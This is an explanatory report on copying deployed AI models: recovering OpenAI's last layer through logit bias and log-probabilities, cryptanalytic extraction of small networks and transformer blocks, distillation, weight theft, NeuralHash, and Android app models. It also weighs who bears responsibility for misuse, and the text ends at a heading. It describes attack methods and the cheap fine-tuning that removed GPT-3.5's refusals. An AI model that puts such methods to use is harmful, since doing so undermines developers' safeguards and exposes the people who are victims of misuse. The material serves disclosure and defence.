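# How deployed AI models are copied, and who is responsible when the copies are misused

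## What can be copied from a deployed model, and what responsibility for a copy means

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted, and only to a small degree from rules that programmers write. The organisation that trains a model, its developer, usually either keeps it on computers it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet, or builds it into a product that customers take home, such as a phone. In both cases, outsiders can try to copy the model without the developer's consent. Researchers call this model extraction or model stealing, whether the outsiders are after the model's weights, its structure or just its behaviour.

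A copy runs outside the developer's control. If someone uses it to do harm, whether the developer should share responsibility with that person depends largely on what the copier obtained and how.

### Weights, logits and the API

Most current models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of one such connection. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs. A large model has billions of weights, and anyone who has the full set can run and alter the model without asking anyone else.

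The weights are the expensive part of a model to produce. In a study of how to protect them, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 English words. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.) A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run them and the model's architecture (the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit). The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

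A language model writes one token at a time. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the calculation behind each token in a form that is useful for understanding how weights can leak:

$$f(p) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W} \cdot g(p))$$

Here $p$ is the text so far. The function $g$ is nearly the whole network, and it turns $p$ into a list of $h$ numbers called the hidden state. The matrix $\mathbf{W}$ is the last layer. It turns the hidden state into a longer list of $l$ raw scores, called logits, one for every token in the model's vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The computer picks a token,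 usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

In LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, $l$ is 32,000. The model therefore calculates 32,000 logits for each token of an answer, but the reader sees only the token.

Customers use a hosted model through an API, an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs while the model stays on the provider's computers. The provider is often the developer, but it can be another company with a licence. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists what customers can get through the API: text, the time the answer took, and sometimes the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a piece of text). The weights, the details of the architecture and the settings that control how the computer picks tokens stay with the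 provider. Most language-model APIs return only text, according to *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Companies whose models reason step by step before answering also tend to hide most of that reasoning.

Model APIs used to reveal more than they do now. Before 2024, OpenAI and Google let customers see some log-probabilities and also raise or lower chosen logits. Both companies changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues showed them what an attacker could do with those features.

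### Four routes to a copy

The attack that prompted those changes calculates some of a model's weights from its answers. Each logit is the sum of the numbers in the hidden state, each multiplied by a weight in the last layer, so every answer carries a little information about those weights. With enough well-chosen questions, an attacker can work backwards to them. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the largest LLaMA model, it holds about 262 million of some 65 billion weights, or 0.4 per cent. Researchers have reconstructed near-exact equivalents of whole networks only when the networks were far smaller and simpler than a modern language model. The experts whom RAND consulted disagreed about whether the method could be extended to a complete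 frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, with answers ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

Attackers can also copy weights from hardware. A model that runs offline on a phone or camera has to keep its weights on the device, and an attacker who owns the device can open it, probe it and measure it for as long as they like. One technique is to exploit a side channel, a physical trace such as power use or radio emission that reveals what the chip is calculating. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) assumed that someone had already planted a malicious circuit in a wireless device. The circuit leaked the weights through a hidden channel, and they tested the approach on four models of different types and sizes. A fully successful attack on a device gives the copier all the weights, perhaps with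 small errors. Devices hold fairly small models, though. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and many experts think a side channel is too slow to carry that much out of a data centre. It could still leak something short and valuable, such as the key that decrypts the weight file.

Distillation imitates a model's behaviour without copying its weights. The copier sends a large number of prompts to one model, the teacher, collects the answers and trains another model, the student, to produce similar ones. The student has its own weights, none of which need match the teacher's. Developers routinely distil their own models to get smaller ones that are cheaper to run. When outsiders do it against the developer's terms, the industry calls it adversarial distillation. According to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, the student's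 quality depends partly on how many answers the copier can collect and how much computing power is available for training.

A copier can also take the file containing the weights. The weights are stored on disks and in memory, and people and programs have to read them for the model to work. RAND counted 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, including phishing for an employee's password, finding a forgotten backup copy, bribing an insider and armed break-ins. The count also includes distillation and calculating weights from the model's answers. Taking the file gives the copier all the weights, exactly as the developer trained them. Some developers publish the file themselves, which makes the model open-weight, so copiers don't need to steal it.

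### Extracted weights and imitated behaviour

The term "extracted weights" fairly describes a last layer calculated from a model's answers, a model read out of a chip, or a stolen file, but not a distilled student model. Writers often blur this distinction, partly because the research literature uses "model extraction" for both kinds of copying. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) lists parameter recovery as a type of "functionality extraction", its term for copying what a model can do. Sun and colleagues separate the two more clearly, into extraction of functionality and extraction of components.

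Journalists and politicians have gone further. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, treats "distillation attacks" and "model extraction attacks" as the same thing. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) describes theft in its headline, while the warning it covers, from three American security agencies, was about Chinese companies that collected answers from American models on a very large scale. A bill before the US House of Representatives on the same conduct is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

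Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, objects to the word because distillers do not break into a developer's systems or download anything from them. The model stays a black box to them, and they receive the kind of output that any paying customer could get. Sokhansanj concedes that mass distillers have used false accounts and trick prompts to learn more than an ordinary customer would, and thinks the law should target that deception. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, objects for a different reason. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he calls "distillation attacks" a "horrible term" because it will taint a technique that universities and companies use legitimately every day.

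Even if mass distillation is harmful, it is worth distinguishing from weight theft, because the difference affects who made the model that did the damage. Stolen weights are the developer's own product, perhaps altered, whereas a distilled student was trained by someone else, who chose the starting model, the training data and any safeguards.

### Developer, copier and misuser

Suppose a developer offers a language model only through an API. The developer has trained it to refuse requests for help breaking into computers. Filters check what customers send and what the model returns, and staff close accounts that look suspicious. These measures are the model's safeguards.

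A copier steals the weight file, which contains the model's learned refusals but not the filters and account checks, which are part of the service. Further training can undo the refusals, and it may not take much training. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qi and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to drop its refusals by training it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's own customisation service, whereas a thief with the file has no provider to get past. In this example, the copier removes the refusals and posts the altered file on a forum. A misuser who has never dealt with the developer or the copier downloads it and uses the model to break into a hospital's network. The hospital loses access to its patient records, cancels operations for two weeks and spends a large sum on repairs.

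Responsibility may change if the copier and the misuser are the same person, or if the copy is a distilled student model that never had safeguards to remove. It may also change if the developer published the weights, since nobody then took anything without consent. Even in that case, Bengio and colleagues write, it is unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. In all these cases, nobody can recall the file once it has spread. A developer can fix a fault in a hosted model for all its customers at once, but it cannot make a stranger install the fix or switch off the stranger's copy.

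### What "responsible" can mean

People who argue over whether the developer is responsible for the hospital's losses may be answering different questions.

The weakest sense of responsibility is causal. The developer contributed to the attack if, without its model, the attack would not have happened, or would have been less likely or less damaging. Many others may have contributed in this sense, including whoever wrote the hospital's vulnerable software. The copy could not exist without the developer's model, but the developer may still not meet this test. If the misuser could have done equal damage with an open-weight model that anyone may download, the theft made little difference. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the risk that an open release adds to what existing models already pose, and the idea also applies to stolen weights. They estimated in February 2026 that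 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If so, a stolen frontier model probably adds most to the danger in the first months after the theft, and less as open models catch up.

People who contribute to a harm ordinarily deserve blame only if they did something wrong, knew or should have known what might follow, and could have acted otherwise. The misuser clearly meets these conditions. The copier very likely does too, having removed the refusals and given the model to strangers. The developer's blame depends on how the weights were lost. A company that left them on an unprotected server after repeated warnings deserves more blame than one that lost them to a foreign intelligence service despite serious defences. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. It seems unfair to blame a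 company for failing to do the impossible, but one may still ask why it trained a dangerous model and connected it to the internet when it knew it could not keep the weights safe.

Legal responsibility, or liability, means owing compensation to a victim or a penalty to the state. Negligence is liability for harm that a person or company causes by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability applies even if they took reasonable care. If the hospital sued the developer for negligence, much of the trial would be about which security precautions were reasonable and whether they would have stopped this thief. Under a strict liability rule, those questions would mostly not matter, and the parties would instead argue about whether the rule covers stolen software and whether the model caused the damage.

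A company can be liable without being to blame, since strict liability may require even a careful company to pay. A careless company may also owe nothing, for instance because a court treats the crime of the thief or the misuser as a superseding cause, a later act that ends the company's liability.

So far, "responsible" has referred to harm already done. It can also refer to a duty to prevent harm, as when a lifeguard is responsible for a beach on a day when nobody drowns. The developer has this kind of duty to prevent copying and misuse, even before any attack. For weights, the duty involves measures like those RAND recommends, such as keeping all copies on a few closely watched systems, cutting the number of people with access, preparing for disloyal insiders and hiring outsiders to attempt a theft. A developer could meet its duty by doing all of this and still lose the file, and the hospital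 would still have suffered. Because nobody can recall a stolen file, the developer has to do nearly all of this work before a theft and can do little afterwards except warn people.

Preventing distillation requires other precautions. The developer has to identify customers who are collecting answers to train a copy and close their accounts, while still selling answers to everyone else. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that this is hard because people also use each of the common distillation methods for harmless purposes.

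## Calculating weights from answers: OpenAI's last layer and small networks

The attack on OpenAI's ada and babbage depends on the shape of a language model's last layer. Attacks on small, complete networks use other methods. As of early December 2026, nobody has published an attack that recovers a whole large language model through its API.

### Why logits reveal the last layer

The last layer's matrix $\mathbf{W}$ has $l$ rows, one for each token, and $h$ columns, one for each number in the hidden state. In the smallest LLaMA model, $h$ is 4,096. Those 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 logits, so the logits can vary in only 4,096 independent ways.

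Consider a toy model with three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The rows of its last layer are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1):

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\\a+b\end{pmatrix}$$

The third logit is always the sum of the first two. Suppose an attacker sends three prompts, and the model turns them into the hidden states (2, 1), (1, 3) and (5, 0). The attacker sees only the logits, which are (2, 1, 3), (1, 3, 4) and (5, 0, 5). The third set is three times the first minus the second. Any further prompt will also give a combination of the first two sets, because all possible sets of logits lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. A plane has two dimensions, so the attacker can conclude that the hidden state has two numbers.

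With a real model, the attacker sends more than $h$ different prompts and makes each resulting list of logits a column of a matrix $\mathbf{Q}$. The rank of $\mathbf{Q}$ is the number of columns left after discarding every column that is a combination of earlier columns. It grows with each new prompt until it reaches $h$, then stops.

Computers round their results, so in practice no column is an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into simple components and order them by size. The first $h$ components are large, and the rest contain only rounding error. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model whose hidden state has 2,048 numbers, component size dropped abruptly after the 2,047th.

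The decomposition also gives the weights, with one gap:

$$\mathbf{Q}=\mathbf{U}\mathbf{\Sigma}\mathbf{V}^{\top},\qquad \mathbf{U}\mathbf{\Sigma}=\mathbf{W}\mathbf{G}$$

The attacker can calculate $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{\Sigma}$, which equals the last layer multiplied by an unknown matrix $\mathbf{G}$ with $h$ rows and $h$ columns. $\mathbf{G}$ is invertible, meaning that some other matrix $\mathbf{G}^{-1}$ undoes it. That is why the answers can't reveal it:

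$$\mathbf{W}\,g(p)=(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{G})\,(\mathbf{G}^{-1}g(p))$$

A model with the last layer $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{G}$ and hidden states $\mathbf{G}^{-1}g(p)$ gives the same logits as the original. In the toy example, one could double the first column of $\mathbf{W}$, so that its rows become (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), and halve $a$ to compensate. Carlini and colleagues proved that for the usual kind of language model, no number of questions can determine $\mathbf{W}$ exactly from the logits alone.

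It may still be possible to determine $\mathbf{G}$, because providers typically round each weight of a large model to 4 or 8 bits for storage. Only one choice of $\mathbf{G}$ would make every recovered weight equal a permitted value. No known method solves this type of problem quickly in every case, although particular cases may be easy.

### Getting the logits out of an API

No commercial API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned full lists of logits. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number between −100 and 100, called a logit bias, to the logits of up to 300 tokens of their choice. Customers use this option to ban words or steer what the model writes.

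Together, the two features let an attacker calculate every token's logit relative to that of the most likely token. Suppose a token's logit is 7 below the most likely token's, too low to make the top five. If the attacker adds 100 to it, the token appears at the top of the list, 93 above the previous leader. Subtracting the 100 gives the original difference of −7. Converting logits to probabilities removes only a constant shared by all the logits, so the attacker needs only these differences.

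Each query could reveal four new logits this way, alongside one reference token. A full list of logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries, and recovering the layer takes at least $h$ lists. Finding $h$ alone takes fewer queries, because the attacker needs only slightly more than $h$ logits for each prompt rather than a full list.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently published the same idea in the same month, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, using the same geometric fact. OpenAI's API did not always return the same numbers for the same query, so they treated it as if it picked at random from a small set of slightly different answers, perhaps because several copies of the model ran on different hardware. They used the gap between the two most likely tokens to identify which of the answers they had received and sort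 the results.

### Results on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues attacked five of OpenAI's models with the company's permission. They found the size of the hidden state for all five but recovered the last layer only for ada and babbage, two older models. To protect the weights of the other three, they didn't extract the last layer and only estimated what it would cost to do so.

| OpenAI model | Hidden state | Cost of finding its size | Cost of the last layer |
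|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The attack took up to 20 million very short queries for ada's layer and up to 40 million for babbage's.

The researchers first checked the method on six open-weight models, where the right answer is public. It gave the size of the hidden state to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because that model's hidden states vary in only 757 independent ways. OpenAI then confirmed that the sizes for its own five models were exactly right. For ada and babbage, the researchers also compared the recovered layers with the real ones after choosing the best possible $\mathbf{G}$, and the typical error was below 0.0007. Random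 weights missed those of the open-weight models by about 0.02. The team then deleted its data on OpenAI's models and, at OpenAI's request, kept the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models secret.

Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that then ran the free version of ChatGPT. From nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities collected in February 2024, they calculated a width between 4,600 and 4,650. They thought the true figure was 4,096, because developers tend to choose powers of two and because any corrupted answers would have inflated the count. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion weights, so they guessed that GPT-3.5 Turbo used about as many for each token. Their guess is plausible, but OpenAI has not publicly confirmed either of the two inferences behind it.

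A copier can do very little with a last layer. In Meta's Llama 2 7B, the layer holds 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million of the model's 6.7 billion (some 2 per cent). It can't produce text without the hidden states that the rest of the network computes. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences. They cared more that anyone had extracted exact weights from a commercial language model at all, since most researchers, including themselves, had thought such attacks impractical.

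Finlayson and colleagues saw a public benefit in the fact that the set of all logits a model can produce is different for almost every model, so it works as a signature. An auditor could use it to notice that a company had changed its model without telling customers, or was selling somebody else's open-weight model under its own name. It might also help a developer show that a suspicious service runs a stolen copy of the developer's weights. However, a little further training changes the signature, so a mismatch wouldn't rule out copying.

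### What OpenAI and Google changed

Carlini and colleagues say they noticed the underlying weakness in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it applied to commercial APIs. They built a working attack in November, and in December they warned every provider they knew to be vulnerable. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

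Both companies restricted queries that ask for log-probabilities and set a logit bias at the same time. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the attack is about ten times cheaper with both features than with only one. The attack is still possible with logit bias alone. An attacker can adjust the bias until the model switches from one token to another, then calculate the logits from the bias at which it switched. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the original attack.

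Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so it had nothing to fix. Finlayson and colleagues thought that removing the feature would stop the attack, since nobody knew how to recover full logits without it, but customers would lose a useful tool. Finlayson and colleagues preferred that providers leave the leak unfixed, because they thought that knowing the size of the hidden state doesn't help a competitor much and that outside auditing builds trust. Carlini and colleagues also listed ways to keep the feature and mislead the attacker. One is to add fake dimensions to the hidden state, which they showed could make GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

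Precautions against this attack were fairly easy to put in place, and OpenAI and Google did so soon after the warning. A developer that ignored such a warning would find it much harder to argue later that it had taken reasonable care.

Log-probabilities can still reveal smaller facts about a model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues used the 20 log-probabilities returned by one query to work out how many bits a model uses for each logit. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from each of them, so the researchers searched for a constant that, when added back, made all 20 numbers fit exactly into a standard number format. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32 bits and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

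### Recovering every weight of a small network

Attempts to recover complete models began with simple ones. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) traces the modern work to Tramèr and colleagues, who in 2016 attacked commercial prediction services that returned precise confidence scores. One type of model they copied was logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability $p$. Anyone who receives $p$ can undo the last step by calculating $\log(p/(1-p))$, which leaves a linear equation in the weights and constant. A model with ten inputs has ten weights and one constant, so eleven suitable questions give enough equations to solve for all of them.

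This doesn't work for a neural network, because each layer bends the result before passing it on. Many networks bend it with a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) showed in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* how an attacker can use these bends. The output of a ReLU network consists of straight pieces that meet at critical points, where one of the network's neurons switches on or off.

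Take a network with one input and one neuron, which calculates

$$f(x)=2\cdot\max(0,\;3x-6)$$

The output is zero until $x$ reaches 2, and then rises by 6 for every unit of $x$. Someone who can only query the function will find the kink at $x=2$ and measure the slope of 6. They can't tell that the 6 is 2 times 3, because $6\cdot\max(0,x-2)$ and $3\cdot\max(0,2x-4)$ give the same output everywhere. This doesn't matter to a copier, since any of these versions would work as well as the original.

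When a neuron has several inputs, the attacker can measure how much the slope changes in the direction of each input. If the neuron calculates $\max(0,\;3x+4y-6)$ and the network doubles the result, the slope changes by 6 along $x$ and by 8 along $y$, so the ratio of the two weights must be 3 to 4. After repeating this for all the neurons in the first layer, the attacker can calculate what that layer does to any input and treat the remaining layers as a smaller network.

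Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a network of about 100,000 weights, trained to recognise handwritten digits, with about 3 million queries in under an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 0.00000003. A deeper network with about 4,000 weights took about 370,000 queries. The researchers compared their attack to codebreaking, in which an analyst feeds chosen messages into a cipher to find its secret key. Cryptographers spent decades designing ciphers that resist such attacks, but neural network designers aim for accuracy, usually without considering them.

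#### Finding out which side of the kink is active

The method's bottleneck was working out on which side of a kink the neuron is active, because the kink may show only where the neuron switches. In the example, the slope increases by 6 at $x=2$. It would also increase by 6 if the neuron calculated $2\cdot\max(0,\;6-3x)$, which is active to the left of 2 and zero to the right. The two functions differ by $6x-12$, a straight line. If other neurons contribute straight lines of their own, the attacker can't tell from the kink alone which function is right.

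The attacker therefore still needs to find each neuron's sign, plus or minus. In general, the 2020 method did this by trying every combination of signs for a layer. A layer of 10 neurons has 1,024 combinations, but a layer of 256 has $2^{256}$, a 78-digit number.

Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced the search with a test they call the neuron wiggle. They started at a critical point and moved the input slightly, in a direction that affects the chosen neuron much more than its neighbours. The change reaches the output on the neuron's active side, but ReLU blocks it on the inactive side. A single trial can mislead because other neurons change too, so they repeated the test at 200 points for each neuron. The time required grows polynomially with the number of neurons (as a fixed power such as $n^3$),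 whereas the old search's time grew exponentially. On a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights, they found all the signs in 32 minutes on a computer with 256 cores.

The attack on the 1.2-million-weight network recovered only the signs of the weights. Liu and colleagues point out that Canales-Martínez and colleagues assumed the attacker already knew the weights apart from their signs, and that the method for finding the weights to that extent had failed beyond the third layer of most networks. They found two reasons for the failure. Deeper in the network, the equations often contain too little information to fix a neuron's weights, and the attacker can mistake a kink from a later layer for one from the layer under attack.

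They corrected both problems and carried out the first attack that recovers a deep network from start to finish in polynomial time. Their networks had eight hidden layers with only eight neurons each, and the one trained on small colour photographs had about 25,000 weights. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's answers were within 0.04 per cent of the original's on 73 per cent of possible inputs. The deepest network fully extracted in this way was therefore far smaller than the one in the 2023 headline result.

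#### Using only the label

All these attacks require the network's raw numerical output, which many services don't provide. An image classifier may return only a label, such as "cat" or "dog". Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, showed that weights can be calculated from labels alone. They looked for inputs on the boundary where the label flips, since the network's two highest scores are equal there. In a ReLU network, the boundary consists of flat pieces, and the angle of each piece carries information about the weights. The networks they attacked had up to 100,000 weights, and the attack took several hours on one processor core.

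Researchers disagree about how well this scales. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) presented a label-only method that runs in polynomial time in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) questioned that claim in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* Researchers are also testing whether developers can train networks to resist extraction. *TraintoDefend* was one attempt, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes a way to get past it by working out which critical points belong to the same neuron.

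### From ReLU networks to transformers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are quite different from the networks above. A transformer is a stack of similar blocks, each with two main parts. The attention part calculates how much each earlier token should count when the model processes the current one, and mixes information from those tokens accordingly. The feed-forward part then processes the result for each token separately. Both parts usually rely on smooth functions, which have no kinks for an attacker to find.

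In 2026, researchers began to recover these parts by other means. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) dealt with a single attention head, one of several units that work side by side in the attention part. If each token is a list of $d$ numbers, the head's main matrix has $d^2$ weights, and recovering it takes a number of queries proportional to $d^2$. The paper describes its setting as somewhat simplified and without immediate implications. By August, *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) had extended the approach to several heads. In the same month, Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, recovered the smooth type of feed-forward part that many current models use. They compared the answers to an input and its exact opposite, which splits the output into two simpler pieces.

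In a real block these parts are connected, so an attacker sees only their combined effect. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, dated 3 December, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) separated them by choosing inputs that make attention predictable. For example, if the last token is all zeros, attention counts every token equally, whatever the attention weights are. The attacker can then measure the total effect of all the heads without knowing what each one contributes. Next, the attacker recovers the feed-forward part, calculates its contribution and removes it from later answers. The remainder comes from attention, and the attacker varies the inputs to separate the heads. A final step adjusts all the estimates together until they fit the observed outputs.

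The largest block had 1,049,088 weights. At this scale, the attack needed only a quarter to half as many queries as there were weights, because each answer was a list of 256 numbers. It also worked when the block calculated with 16 bits per number, as commercial models often do. Most earlier attacks had relied on 64 bits or more. With the less precise of two 16-bit formats, the copy's output was off by at most 0.8 per cent.

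This is a large step from a single attention head in January, but the block was a synthetic one that the researchers built for the test. Llama 2 7B has 32 blocks with about 200 million weights each. Zheng and colleagues list only one attack on several connected blocks, by Lin and colleagues in November 2026. It used small synthetic models and much more precise arithmetic than any commercial service uses.

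### Why a frontier model is still out of reach

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why the attacks on ReLU networks don't carry over to commercial language models. Two of them, smooth functions and components such as attention, no longer hold for a single block. A third, low numerical precision, has become less of a problem. The other two were that the models are large and that customers can only send tokens.

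The restriction to tokens matters because nearly all these methods depend on changing an input very slightly or setting it to an exact value. Zheng and colleagues let the attacker feed any list of numbers into the block. An API customer has to choose tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model converts each one into a list of numbers that the customer can't see or adjust. The customer therefore can't enter an input that is, for example, one-millionth of the way from "cat" to "dog".

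Small errors also build up with depth, because an attacker who works through the layers one at a time uses the earlier layers to calculate what goes into the next. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov found that an error of about one in a million in the first layer grew to one in ten thousand in the second, which could be enough to make the third unrecoverable. They developed a way to refine the estimates after each layer, but they assumed 64-bit arithmetic. Nobody has shown how to control the errors over dozens of blocks when each answer is accurate to only two or three digits.

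Starting from the last layer doesn't avoid this problem. Someone who has that layer and the full logits can calculate the hidden state that enters it, up to the unknown matrix $\mathbf{G}$. This is close to the output that the newer attacks on transformers require, so the two approaches might one day be combined. But Carlini and colleagues explain that their method relies on the last layer being purely linear, and that a single non-linear step breaks it. They answered "probably not" to the question of whether it could be extended to a whole model.

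When an API returns only tokens that the model picked at random, an attacker has to send the same prompt many times and count the answers to estimate the probability of a single token. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tries. Measuring a probability of 50 per cent to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 250,000 answers, and measuring it to within one part in a million takes about 250 billion. If the provider lets customers switch off the randomness, an attacker can see which token is most likely but not by how much, much like an attacker who has only the labels from an image classifier.

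The number of weights may be less of an obstacle than it seems. The largest LLaMA model has about 65 billion weights of 16 bits each, or roughly a trillion bits. One token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry at most 15 bits, so about 70 billion tokens could in principle hold the whole model. At half a cent per thousand tokens, they would cost $350,000. A real attack would need far more tokens, because most of the text a model writes is predictable and reveals little about individual weights. A well-funded copier could still afford a lot of tokens, but would lack a method for choosing the questions and calculating the weights from the answers.

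## Reading models out of phones and chips

When a model runs on a device, its weights are stored there, and only packaging or encryption protects them. A copier who owns the device can try to read the weights directly rather than calculate them from the model's answers.

### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021, Apple was planning to have iPhones check photos for known child sexual abuse material before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. The check relied on NeuralHash, a model that turns a picture into a short code called a hash. NeuralHash produces perceptual hashes, which should stay the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture, so that a phone can still match it against a list of hashes of illegal images. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes.

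Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how it works. A neural network $M$ with 1.8 million weights turns the picture $x$ into 128 numbers. A fixed matrix $\mathbf{B}$ turns these into 96 other numbers, and the hash records only whether each of them is positive:

$$h_i(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } (\mathbf{B}\,M(x))_i>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

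The NeuralHash model was already in iOS 14.3, an earlier version of the iPhone's operating system, as Schneier noted in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021). A developer using the pseudonym Asuhariet Ygvar found it and published a way to convert it to a standard format that ordinary computers can run. Within hours, researchers had made two completely different images with the same hash, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple CSAM system tricked, but easy to guard against*.

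Having the weights makes this fairly easy. The attacker can calculate how each pixel affects each of the 96 numbers, then adjust the pixels until all 96 have the right sign. Struppek and colleagues took the network from a Mac and tried to give 10,000 ordinary photos the hashes of unrelated pictures of dogs, which stood in for the illegal images. They succeeded with about 91 per cent of the photos, and the changes were often hard to see.

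Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* describes two ways to misuse a copy of Apple's NeuralHash scanner. Someone could alter an illegal image so that the scanner misses it, or send an innocent person harmless-looking images that the scanner flags. The second also requires a hash from Apple's secret list. Apple replied that the published version wasn't the final one and that it had never meant the algorithm to be secret. Apple would act only after an account had 30 matches, and would then check the images with a second, secret hash on its servers and with human reviewers. These checks would probably have caught most attempts to frame someone, but they would not have caught illegal images that the scanner missed.

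*Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, reports that Apple withdrew the plan but left the model on its devices, and hasn't disclosed what it now does there. They extracted a later version from an iPhone and ran it on unaltered photographs of faces. A good 96-bit hash should need about $2^{48}$ pictures, or 280 trillion, before two different ones match by chance. They found several matches after about 65,000, and Apple reproduced their results. Apple had put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year, and the researchers knew of no rigorous outside test of that figure. Extracting the model therefore helped outsiders check Apple's system as well as attack it.

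### Models inside Android apps

Unprotected models are common. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained models. Of these, 602 (41 per cent) stored the models without encryption, so anyone could copy them by unpacking the app.

Encryption protects the file in storage, but the app has to decrypt the weights into memory to run the model, and someone who controls the phone can read them there. Sun and colleagues report that they extracted models from 66 per cent of the protected apps using deliberately simple methods. They also report that 347 apps, or 43 per cent of all those with protected models, contained one of 18 distinct models they had extracted.

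App companies often license models from specialist suppliers such as SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, so a few models can affect many apps. Sun and colleagues found 81 apps that used the same encrypted model for liveness detection, which checks that a camera is seeing a live person and not a photograph. A fraudster with a copy could practise fooling the model in private and then try the same trick on all 81 apps. Sun and colleagues also found 60 cases in which different companies used the same model licence, including one licence that 12 companies shared. They thought some of this use was probably illegal.

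*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a later study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. Some developers build the model into the app's program code instead of storing it as a separate file, but researchers can also reverse this. One of their tools rebuilt 18 common models with 99 per cent accuracy. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the available defences and found that they still gave only partial protection and often made the model slower or harder to deploy. Watermarking, one of these defences, can help a developer prove that a copy came from its model, but it doesn't prevent copying.

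### Measuring the chip

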